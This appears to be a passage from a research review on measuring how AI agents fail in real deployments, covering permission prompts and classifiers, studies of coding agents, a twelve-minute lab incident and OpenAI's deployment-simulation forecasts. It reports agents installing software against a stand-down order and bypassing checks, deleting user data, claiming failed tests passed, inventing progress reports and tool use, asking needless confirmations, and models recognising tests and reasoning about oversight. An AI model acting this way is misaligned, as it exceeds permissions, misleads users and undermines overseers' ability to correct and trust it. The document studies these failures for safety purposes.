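The study's 73 per cent figure includes humans who seemed to be involved, whether or not they paid attention. Newer data come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August to explain a change in how the product asks for permission. Users approved 97 per cent of its permission prompts. This does not prove that they were careless, since most of the requested actions were probably safe. If exactly 97 per cent were safe, an attentive user would have approved the same share.

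An experiment gives a better idea of how attentive people are. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and did not know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

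The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone with a live database at risk. But even if real users were three times as vigilant, they would approve more than half of such commands. Anthropic used the experiment to argue for auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

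Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session, and harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

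The published percentages count failures, but only as a share of flagged sessions. Suppose there are a million sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flag 1,000 with manual approval and 5,000 in auto mode. The percentages would then give 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 120 in auto mode. Auto mode would have the lower rate among flagged sessions but nearly twice as many harmful sessions in total. Other invented numbers could just as easily favour auto mode. To compare the two, a reader needs to know how many sessions each had and how often the safety systems missed serious harm. Users also chose their mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

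### Looking for failures in conversations

Another approach is to have a model read whole sessions and judge how they ended. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. When the model rated the user's expertise in the task as intermediate or higher, 91 to 92 per cent of sessions were at least partly successful. Only 28 to 33 per cent reached "verified success", which also required hard evidence such as passing tests or saved code changes.

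The failure rate is 8 or 9 per cent if failure means a session without even partial success, and about 70 per cent if it means a session without verified success. The higher figure includes many sessions that may have gone well without leaving proof. It can also depend on how users communicate. Managers had slightly more verified successes than software engineers, and Anthropic thinks this may be partly because managers were more likely to confirm that they had got what they wanted.

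Both rates measure success by what the user set out to do. An agent that fixed a bug but also deleted an unrelated folder could still count as successful. Anthropic did not know whether anyone later used the code. It also excluded sessions that ran without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and where unnoticed failures may well be more common.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by university researchers, counted failures more directly. The researchers collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public software projects and looked for points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 found 29,896 candidate episodes. On a second pass, it rejected nearly half because the conversation did not support them. In some of the rejected episodes, the model had found fault with something the developer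 had not minded. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93 per cent of that sample to be genuine.

In 38 per cent of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 23 per cent it misreported its own work, for instance by claiming that a failed test had passed. An episode could have both labels. In about 90 per cent of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and in another 8 per cent the damage was easy to reverse. In eleven episodes, the damage was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

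Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is a rate of one per 1,870 sessions, but the count of eleven is uncertain. GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts on the severity of only 64 of 100 episodes. A random sample of 100 would also probably contain none of the hard-to-reverse cases, so it can't show how many of them the model misclassified. All the sessions came from developers who made their logs public, so private company projects, where an agent might have access to a live database, are under-represented.

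Failures in the study also appeared to cluster. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had a 52 per cent chance of containing one, compared with 34 per cent after a session without any. If the overall rate is stable, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.18 between neighbouring sessions. An analyst who treated all 20,574 sessions as independent would therefore be too confident in the results.

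Tang and colleagues also show why usage data matters for measuring trends. From February 2025 to April 2026, broken instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes, but the number of episodes per user message fell. These failures therefore did not necessarily become more common, although a list of failures alone could suggest that agents were becoming less obedient and less honest.

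Because Tang and colleagues relied on visible objections, their count omits failures that developers quietly fixed or never noticed. OpenAI tried a less explicit signal in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most of which probably did not involve agents. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how models searched for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then assessed whether ChatGPT's behavior might explain the change. The models grouped the problems into themes, so nobody had to list the failures in advance.

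Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one example, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all their data. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports. A test written in advance might easily have missed either failure.

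Searching only conversations in which sentiment worsens is more efficient, but it can still miss most violations. Suppose that sentiment worsens in 10 per cent of 100,000 conversations, and that violations occur in 2 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the others. The search would cover 200 conversations with violations and miss 900, or 82 per cent of the total.

The violations the search missed would also differ from the ones it found. A user who receives a confident but false answer may leave satisfied, and a user who gets help with a scam may be delighted. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The search caught it only because the user's message expressed distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". The data also exclude users whose settings do not allow OpenAI to use their conversations, and those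 users may ask about different things.

Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its own staff's coding agents over five months and found no real case at the highest severity. That result depends on the detector, and OpenAI cannot yet say with confidence how many cases its monitor misses.

### What practitioners report

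Companies that build and run agents are better placed than model providers to learn whether an email reached the right customer. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or a pilot phase.

Of the systems whose developers answered the question, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. This suggests that people use these systems more cautiously than Claude Code, where one user message led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Part of the difference arises because the survey gives a system with a million daily users the same weight as one with a few hundred, whereas samples of calls or sessions give more weight to heavily used systems.

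The survey also found that 74 per cent of deployed systems relied on people to check the agent's work. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so even with a random sample the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 57 to 86 per cent. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through events and their own professional networks. Teams that had abandoned an agent because it kept failing would also be missing from the data on deployed systems. Pan and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

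The interviews suggest that even these companies often lack a reliable count of failures. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on monitoring, user feedback and comparisons between versions. For AI agents that handle insurance, feedback comes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients, so a wrong decision could look like a success for weeks.

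Many teams responded to unreliability by restricting what their agents could do. One agent that helps engineers investigate faults can write bug reports but cannot change live systems. It could run for years without deleting a database, but that would be very little evidence of how the same model would behave if it had permission to delete one.

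## Close accounts of single deployments

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, an unauthorised installation would appear as a few unconnected commands. A close account of one deployment keeps the commands in order and adds the agent's instructions, the surrounding conversation, the moment when a human stepped in, and any damage discovered later. Kumar and colleagues point out that general incident databases do not record such details consistently. Close accounts can also capture failures that nobody provoked, whereas the participants in *Agents of Chaos* were trying to break the agents.

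### Twelve minutes in a university lab

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati lab that uses six AI agents in its research. The primary agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run commands without approval. A second agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed work only when the lab's head opened a session with it. The primary agent's instructions told it to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking. The instructions did not mention installing software.

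Six hours before the incident, the head showed both agents a new tool for developers. The primary agent recommended "immediate installation". The reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown a need for it, and the head decided to wait. The reviewing agent then messaged the primary agent to stand down, and the primary agent acknowledged the message. Nothing technically enforced this instruction, so the primary agent could still install the tool.

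Later that day, the head forwarded the primary agent an enthusiastic social media thread about the same tool, for discussion. Its writers addressed human developers, and it contained no hidden instructions for an AI.

| Minutes after the thread | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The head asks for "any insights from today". The agent replies that the lab's systems are brittle, citing real faults from that day, and presents the tool as the solution. |
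| 2–3 | The head replies "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent writes that it will install the tool "with your approval" and starts in the same turn. |
| 3 | The installer asks for confirmation, which the agent cannot give interactively. The command aborts. |
| 4 | The agent repeats the command with an option that skips the question. It installs 107 components and overwrites the registry of the lab's own ones. |
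| 6 | The agent tries to set up the tool's login, but a program is missing. |
| 7 | The agent installs that program for the whole machine. |
| 9 | The login fails again because it needs another package. |
| 10 | The agent tries to install the package as an administrator. The system refuses. |
| 12 | The head writes "Wait, what are you installing?" and then "Stop". The agent stops. |

Three times, when a command failed, the agent ran another that skipped a check or reached further into the system, without asking whether it had permission.

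The reviewing agent found the machine-wide program 18 hours after the incident and removed it. It did not notice the 107 components, or that the registry no longer listed the lab's 17 original ones. A fuller examination found both problems three days after the incident. An incident report based on the first review would have described only the program and omitted these two problems.

### What the records can prove

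Cuadros and Maiga match each of their main claims to a log, message, configuration file or transcript. Readers can therefore judge the claims one at a time, and the support for them varies widely.

| Claim | Evidence | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installed 107 components | Command log and a listing of 124 directories, 17 of them original | Settles it |
| It overwrote the registry | Comparison of the file before and after | Settles it |
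| It did not wait for approval | Conversation log, with the announcement and the first command in one turn | Settles it |
| It knew of the decision to wait | The stand-down message and the agent's acknowledgement | Shows that it received the message, but not that the message was still in the text the model was reading six hours later |
| "Continué" meant "keep talking" | Conversation log and the speaker's habits | Settles which word the head used; the meaning rests partly on the speaker's own account |
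| No rule covered installing software | The lab's configuration files | Settles it if the files are complete |
| The thread persuaded the agent | The order of events and the agent's later answers | Leaves it open |

The agent gave three different explanations of its own conduct, so they are of little help with the last row. Right after the head stopped it, the agent said it had taken "continué" for permission. The next day it told the reviewing agent that the installation had failed because a package was missing, as if that were the only problem. When the head later questioned it in detail, it called its conduct a "catastrophic error" and wrote that the thread had made the tool's benefits seem to outweigh the order to stand down.

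Cuadros and Maiga conclude that investigators should question an agent in a structured way and not rely on what it volunteers. The structured interview produced a more useful description of the failure, but the more self-critical answer is not necessarily more accurate, since the head's questions shaped it. Some details are also doubtful. The agent wrote that it had found the lab's systems brittle just before the thread arrived, but in the published log it first says so after the thread arrived. It also placed the order to stand down both "earlier that day" and "yesterday". Cuadros and Maiga treat the interview as a generated story and give the logs priority.

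The logs support some causal claims. The last package was not installed because the system refused the administrator command, and the run ended because a human noticed it. The logs can't show that the thread caused the installation, because the agent had already recommended the tool, had conflicting instructions, and was not prevented from installing software. It may also have lost track of the order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga identified six persuasive features in the thread, such as claims that the tool is popular and easy to install. But they identified them afterwards, and they concede that most technology announcements have similar features.

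The day offers one rough comparison. Six hours earlier, the agent had seen an enthusiastic thread about the tool and had only recommended installing it, so a thread like this was not enough by itself to make the agent go further, at least on that occasion. The second time, the reviewing agent took no part in the conversation and the head replied "continué", and either difference might have been decisive. The lab had also recorded about two weeks of operation without a comparable incident, but this is weak evidence that such incidents are rare. An agent that caused one a month on average would still have about a 60 per cent chance of going two weeks without one.

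The main practical advice applies whatever the cause. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that software should enforce a refusal, so that an agent cannot override it regardless of what it reads. In this incident, the written guidelines and the message both failed, but the lack of administrator rights was an effective barrier.

### Three longer studies

Three other accounts cover longer stretches of an agent's work, which a report of a single incident leaves out. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code as it diagnoses faults in a live system that sends marketing messages. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) documents the agents that Alzahrani used for his own research, teaching and software. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) reports on software that keeps an agent running for weeks with a lasting memory.

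| | Pinto | Alzahrani | Brady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 10 days | 115 days | 23 days, 19 of them in operation |
| Material | 27 sessions, about 3,000 tool calls | 75,671 log records from 96 days | 494 narrative entries, 24,035 technical log entries |
| Unit of analysis | A database incident | The researcher and agents together | An episode |
| Selection | All eight database incidents that the team worked on with the agent | 889 events found with keywords and rules | Five episodes chosen from 98 keyword matches |
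| Evidence beyond the agent's own text | Code changes, deployment and workload records | Session logs and file inventories | Technical logs; at least one diagnosis confirmed by the developer |

Pinto's study is the closest of the three to a deployment record because he included every database incident that the team worked on with the agent in those ten days. Five of the eight incidents began with a wrong diagnosis, which is therefore the actual proportion for that team and period. In a sixth incident, the first fix removed the symptom but not the cause.

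He compared three kinds of evidence: the agent's transcripts, the history of changes to the code, and records of what the company deployed and how heavily customers used the system. The transcripts show what the agent believed it had fixed, which can differ from what it had changed in the code. Three days before the study period, for example, the agent reported a fix as done that had never reached the code, although it later noticed this itself.

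All five wrong diagnoses concerned faults that arise only when many processes use the database at once. For example, one process may lock a row that another needs, and the lock is gone by the time anyone looks. The agent could read all the code but could not query the live database directly, so it had to guess a cause, have a fix deployed and see whether the fault returned. In one case, it proposed six wrong causes for slow sending before it found the right one, a limit on how much work a retry process took on in each pass.

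The team eventually resolved seven of the eight incidents, so an aggregate success rate would not show the wrong fixes along the way or what those fixes had in common.

Pinto asked whether lack of access to information or poor reasoning limited the agent. He found missing access in all five cases and a reasoning error in four, and concluded that access was the main constraint. A difference of one case in five is weak support for that conclusion. He counts the retry limit case as mixed because the agent could have read the limit in a configuration file but lacked access to the live measurements that would have shown it was causing the delay.

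He also argues that in all four mixed cases, only evidence from the live system corrected the error. But in his account of one case, the agent noticed a line of code that contradicted its guess. The access gaps were real and probably harmful, but it is much less clear whether they mattered more than the reasoning errors.

### Builder, user and judge

In each of these studies, the person who ran the agent also judged what had happened. Cuadros built and operated the lab's system and took part in the incident. Pinto worked for the company, directed the agent, classified all the evidence alone and used Claude Code to help analyse its own transcripts. Alzahrani describes himself as user, designer, data source, analyst and beneficiary. Brady wrote the software that the report presents.

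This arrangement makes sense because an outsider would probably not have known that "continué" was the speaker's habitual way of saying "keep talking", and few companies would let an outsider read their engineers' sessions. But someone who has spent months on a system may judge it kindly, or may interpret every failure as the problem they already wanted to solve. Having a second person classify the events without seeing the first labels could show how much the results depend on the author, but none of the four studies reports such a check. Outsiders cannot easily do the check either. Pinto cannot share his raw data, Cuadros and Maiga offer unredacted material on request and with restrictions, and Alzahrani was still preparing an anonymised list of events. Brady plans to publish redacted logs.

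Choosing episodes afterwards is a bigger problem for Brady's study than for Pinto's. The five episodes are "capability demonstrations", chosen to illustrate what the system makes possible, and Brady says they are not a representative sample. In one, the agent noticed that records of its own activity were missing and correctly identified the fault. To judge how often its diagnoses are right, a reader would also need to see the other 93 keyword matches, some of which may contain confident diagnoses of faults that didn't exist. The keywords would also tend to miss faults that the agent never noticed. Brady did not rigorously check accuracy.

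The study's success rate has a related problem. Of the 494 narrative entries, 383 (77.5 per cent) are labelled successes, but a language model within the system wrote the entries. Such labels were unreliable in another of the five episodes, in which the agent delegated coding tasks to a second agent five times. Four of these attempts came back marked as successful although the second agent had only described the code it would run.

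Keyword counts can also combine events that have little in common. Alzahrani's 889 events include safety checks, corrected mistakes, new rules and outright failures. A link that he checked before publication and an email that an agent sent twice could each count as one event. In the main text, he divides 889 by the 96 active days and reports 9.26 events per day, but in the supplement he warns that the total "should not be used as a rate" until he has classified the events. The warning is correct, because a rise in the daily figure could mean that the agents were failing more often or that their user was checking them more carefully.

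Alzahrani's study starts on 31 January 2026, but the logs he could recover start on 2 February. Losing two days out of 115 makes little difference to the totals, though the first days of a new system may well be unusually prone to failure. The data on tokens, the units of text that a model processes, cover only 25 days in May.

The logs contain 2,385 tool calls but 18,596 messages with tool results, nearly eight for every recorded call. Since a call normally returns one result, many calls are probably missing or recorded in another form. A failure rate calculated with 2,385 as the denominator could therefore be several times too high. Alzahrani also did not systematically count failed or abandoned work, so the number of attempts behind the 482 recorded completed outputs is unknown.

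The agents also changed during the studies. Brady used seven models during the deployment and kept adjusting the safety checks, which blocked or modified 37 per cent of the actions and messages they assessed. That figure is an average over several versions of the system and may not match the rate for any one of them. In Pinto's study, the open-weights model DeepSeek handled about 79 per cent of the model calls and Claude Opus about 17 per cent. Because he did not record which model proposed which diagnosis, he can't say whether a stronger model would have avoided some of the errors.

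A change of this sort is less of a problem for an account of a single event. Cuadros and Maiga's lab added a strict rule on installations after the incident, but that does not change what the logs show about the twelve minutes before the incident.

### From one mechanism to a general claim

The best reason to study single cases is that they can show how a failure happens, which totals often hide. In one of Brady's episodes, the second agent, which wrote code, had a tool for asking the human operator a question. Because of a design error, text sent through the tool entered the main agent's input as if the operator had typed it, so the second agent could in effect give the main agent orders in the operator's name. Usage statistics would have counted these messages as ordinary human input. The main agent noticed odd patterns in the conversation and described the fault, which Brady reports was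 then confirmed. The fault needed fixing however often it occurred, and the tool no longer works that way.

Claiming that the same mechanism operates in other systems is a much larger step. For the Cincinnati incident, an easy start would be to give the same model the stored conversation, up to the word "continué", a few hundred times in a sandbox and count how often it starts the installation. Researchers could then change one thing at a time, by replacing the thread with a neutral description of the tool, removing the order to stand down, or changing the head's reply to "tell me more". If installations became rare only when the reply changed, the ambiguous word would matter more than the persuasive thread. Cuadros and Maiga call for this kind of experiment, with other models as well. Pinto similarly proposes replaying his incidents on the same model, with and without access to the live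 database.

Similar events elsewhere would also help, if they really are similar. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw that deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her approval. She believes that it lost this instruction when it summarised its conversation history. Both cases suggest that an instruction given only as a message may not restrain an agent. But if her explanation is right, her agent no longer had the instruction, whereas the Cincinnati agent may have had it and acted against it. A better summary would help only when the instruction has been lost, while a lock enforced by software could prevent both failures.

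Even if experiments confirm a mechanism in many models, its frequency remains unknown until someone also counts the sessions in which the agent obeyed such an order.

### Real sessions without rates

An account drawn entirely from real work can still lack that information. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, list 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built for climate and earth science between 2023 and 2026. They included incidents that were recorded at the time or could be traced to a particular session, log, code change or published output. They warn that the list is not a sample and that "no rates should be inferred" from its counts. In the terms used here, it is a vulnerability catalogue whose entries come from development and use.

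Its entries are valuable because many of the failures produced plausible answers and no error message. In ClimSight, a system that answers questions about local climate, a mistake in handling longitudes lasted about fourteen months. Users who asked about anywhere in the Western Hemisphere got temperatures from the same latitude near the prime meridian. For more than two years, another mistake swapped latitude and longitude in searches for local species. When a search for an inland garden returned a deep-sea fish, the language model explained the fish as a sign that the sea was nearby. These answers repeatedly passed casual review.

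The group compiled the list to support a proposal for how scientific data should be prepared for agents, and matched the incidents to parts of that proposal or to other safeguards. This may have influenced which incidents it included. The counts also depend on how well each system's use was recorded. CMIP-Forge, which analyses climate models, has 260 transcripts from 117 sessions. Kuznetsov and colleagues could classify all the transcripts and report how often each failure occurred in that set. They could not do this for most of ClimSight's history, because the group kept few formal logs while the system was in use.

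## Whether tests predict what deployment shows

A developer with good deployment logs from one model can also use them to predict how often the next model will fail. OpenAI tried this method, called Deployment Simulation, with ChatGPT conversations and compared the forecasts with ones based on difficult test prompts (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

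### Replaying old conversations

Suppose ChatGPT runs on model A and OpenAI is about to release model B. The researchers take a random sample of the messages users sent to A and keep each conversation up to and including that message. B then writes a new reply in place of A's. Another model, the grader, checks the new replies for each kind of misbehaviour. If it finds hateful content in 20 of every 100,000 replies, that rate is the forecast for B. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of B's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

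The study tracks 20 categories of behaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven of the categories concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing the result of a tool. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The main results therefore cover chat and little of the work that agents do.

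The difficult prompts were OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already uses them in release decisions. They cover nine of the 20 categories, all of them types of harmful content. Since both sets of conversations come from real users, the comparison mainly shows the effect of testers picking out hard cases.

### How good the forecasts were

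Across three releases, a failure became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare after the release in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, three on extremism and two on help with violence. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change and were counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 out of 10. Counting the extremism cases as misses is fair, because a test that every model passes is a poor guide to change, but one of the changes may have been due to chance. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the observed rate fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 replies, or from about four replies to about two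 in samples of roughly 200,000.

A developer can't expect 92 per cent of its forecasts to be right, because nobody knows before a release which failures will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, forecasts from the simulation were right 20 times and forecasts from the difficult prompts 16 times.

The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which is that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues found no evidence that it was better on average (p = 0.66). These are six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies:

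| Behaviour | Previous model | Simulation's forecast | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.67. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in any of these models, and almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation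 of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates, with a median error of about 1.5 times for both.

The simulation still has some use, mainly for predicting larger changes. It gave a better forecast than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A forecast of no change is often accurate, but a developer can't use it to anticipate that a failure is about to triple, as lying about tools did.

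The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The original forecasts were better than those from the difficult prompts in 7 of 9 categories, though the average difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13). With the new forecasts, the evidence looked much stronger (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in their calculation for the difficult prompts, and correcting it weakened the new result to 6 of 9 categories and p = 0.047. They say this should not count as confirmation. Publishing all three versions was good practice, and together they give a less favourable picture than 92 against 54 per cent.

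The same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, so its consistent errors cancel out in the comparison, and better forecasts wouldn't fix this. Suppose a failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags another 50, both before and after the release. The forecast and the observed rate will then agree at 55, which is eleven times the true rate. The study therefore tests whether the simulation predicts what the grader will flag. OpenAI had validated the graders, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the one for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, meaning that more of its flags are false alarms.

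The graders for deception also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If that reasoning stops revealing what the model is doing, the graders could miss failures, leaving them out of both the forecast and the observed rate. OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A failure without a test

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. It is less serious than deleting a database, but a user could wrongly believe that the model had looked something up. Few people compiling a list of possible failures would have thought of it, and no one at OpenAI had written a test for it.

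Williams and colleagues later replayed old conversations with GPT-5.1 and had an automated audit look for new kinds of misbehaviour. They conclude that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release. A replay can reveal such a failure even if the old conversations contain no trace of it, because the new model writes the replies. This is encouraging, but it is one success with a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. They knew of no other significant new type of misbehaviour in these releases, so they had no other case on which to test the audit.

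The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new types. The researchers take this as evidence for their prediction that no new type would occur in more than about one in 35,000 replies. Their calculation assumes the audit catches every new type that appears at least ten times in roughly 700,000 conversations, and one retrospective success is weak evidence for this.

The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer with GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, at 21 times the forecast rate. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages a second time. Because the messages were the same, any difference in the rate had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors arose this way. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software behind ChatGPT,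 and they have since corrected it. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The remaining error comes from using past users to stand in for future ones. Rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations. Even those can't show how people will use a more capable model, such as whether they will give it harder tasks or check its work less. The replay also stops after one reply, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted. Simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but it might for an agent whose early mistake affects an hour of later work.

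OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for such rare failures.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate its failure rate in deployment. A test could also overstate that rate, since a model that thinks a situation is a game may do things it would not do to a real company.

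The researchers used copies of GPT-5.2 to measure this. One copy read finished conversations and classified each as real use or a test. Others searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was in a safety test, and for any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it, which the researchers call metagaming.

| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
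|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against people's wishes) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column is less alarming than it looks, because the model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and recognising an exam need not change how the questions are answered. The other two columns are more worrying, because in those runs the model reasoned about the test while deciding what to do. The figures in those columns also vary greatly between tests. The 26.8 per cent comes almost entirely from one test, which accounts for about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming runs. In eight of the fifteen scheming tests, the model never mentioned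 a safety test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A successful attack recorded in a catalogue proves a weakness even if the agent recognised the test, but a refusal may depend on that recognition and so may not carry over to deployment. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, argues that assessments would probably miss even a consistently misaligned model if the model could recognise the assessments and hide its intentions.

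A deployment record largely avoids the problem because there is usually no test for the model to recognise, and the replayed conversations seem to share this advantage. But a model that reasons about oversight may still behave differently when it expects that someone is monitoring its real work.

Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain why the difficult prompts gave worse forecasts. Those prompts also come from real conversations, and the researchers did not measure whether GPT-5.2 could recognise them as tests. More likely, earlier models' failures are a narrow and outdated sample of what a new model will face. Written tests may not have to be recognisable either. Ivanov, an independent researcher, claims in a forum comment to have made tests for scheming that are indistinguishable from real use, though nobody seems to have verified this.

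### Replaying the work of coding agents

A chat reply depends mostly on the text before it, but an agent's next step also depends on files, servers and the results of its earlier commands. These have usually changed by the time researchers run a replay. Giving the unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the researchers want to predict.

They therefore had a second model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. The second model could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. The team tested this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's own staff. To check how realistic the simulations were, GPT-5.4 compared pairs of real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the second model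 had none of these resources and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, which is about what random guessing would give.

A simulated run can be convincing without being accurate. For example, when an agent tries to delete a folder, the second model might return a plausible message saying that the agent lacks permission, even though the real system would have allowed the deletion. The comparison might not expose the mistake, and the run would show a harmless failed attempt instead of a deletion. The team had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that the judge chose the simulated run 42 per cent of the time.

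A better check is whether forecasts about agents come true, and a little evidence suggests they can. OpenAI predicted from a simulation that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. It then monitored its staff's real use and found increases "of similar magnitude". OpenAI gives no figures for the comparison, so readers cannot tell how close the forecast was.

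There is also little evidence for chat after the first study. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the method as still experimental and included forecasts for ChatGPT, but OpenAI has since changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with what happened. The GPT-5.6 card reports median errors of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. These figures come from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, so they measure how realistic the simulation is, not how well it predicts a new model's behaviour.

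OpenAI still uses the method for agents. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers may give their agents quite different work and permissions.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT logs, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and compared the results with real ChatGPT use.

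Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but choosing between two similar models on that basis would be risky.

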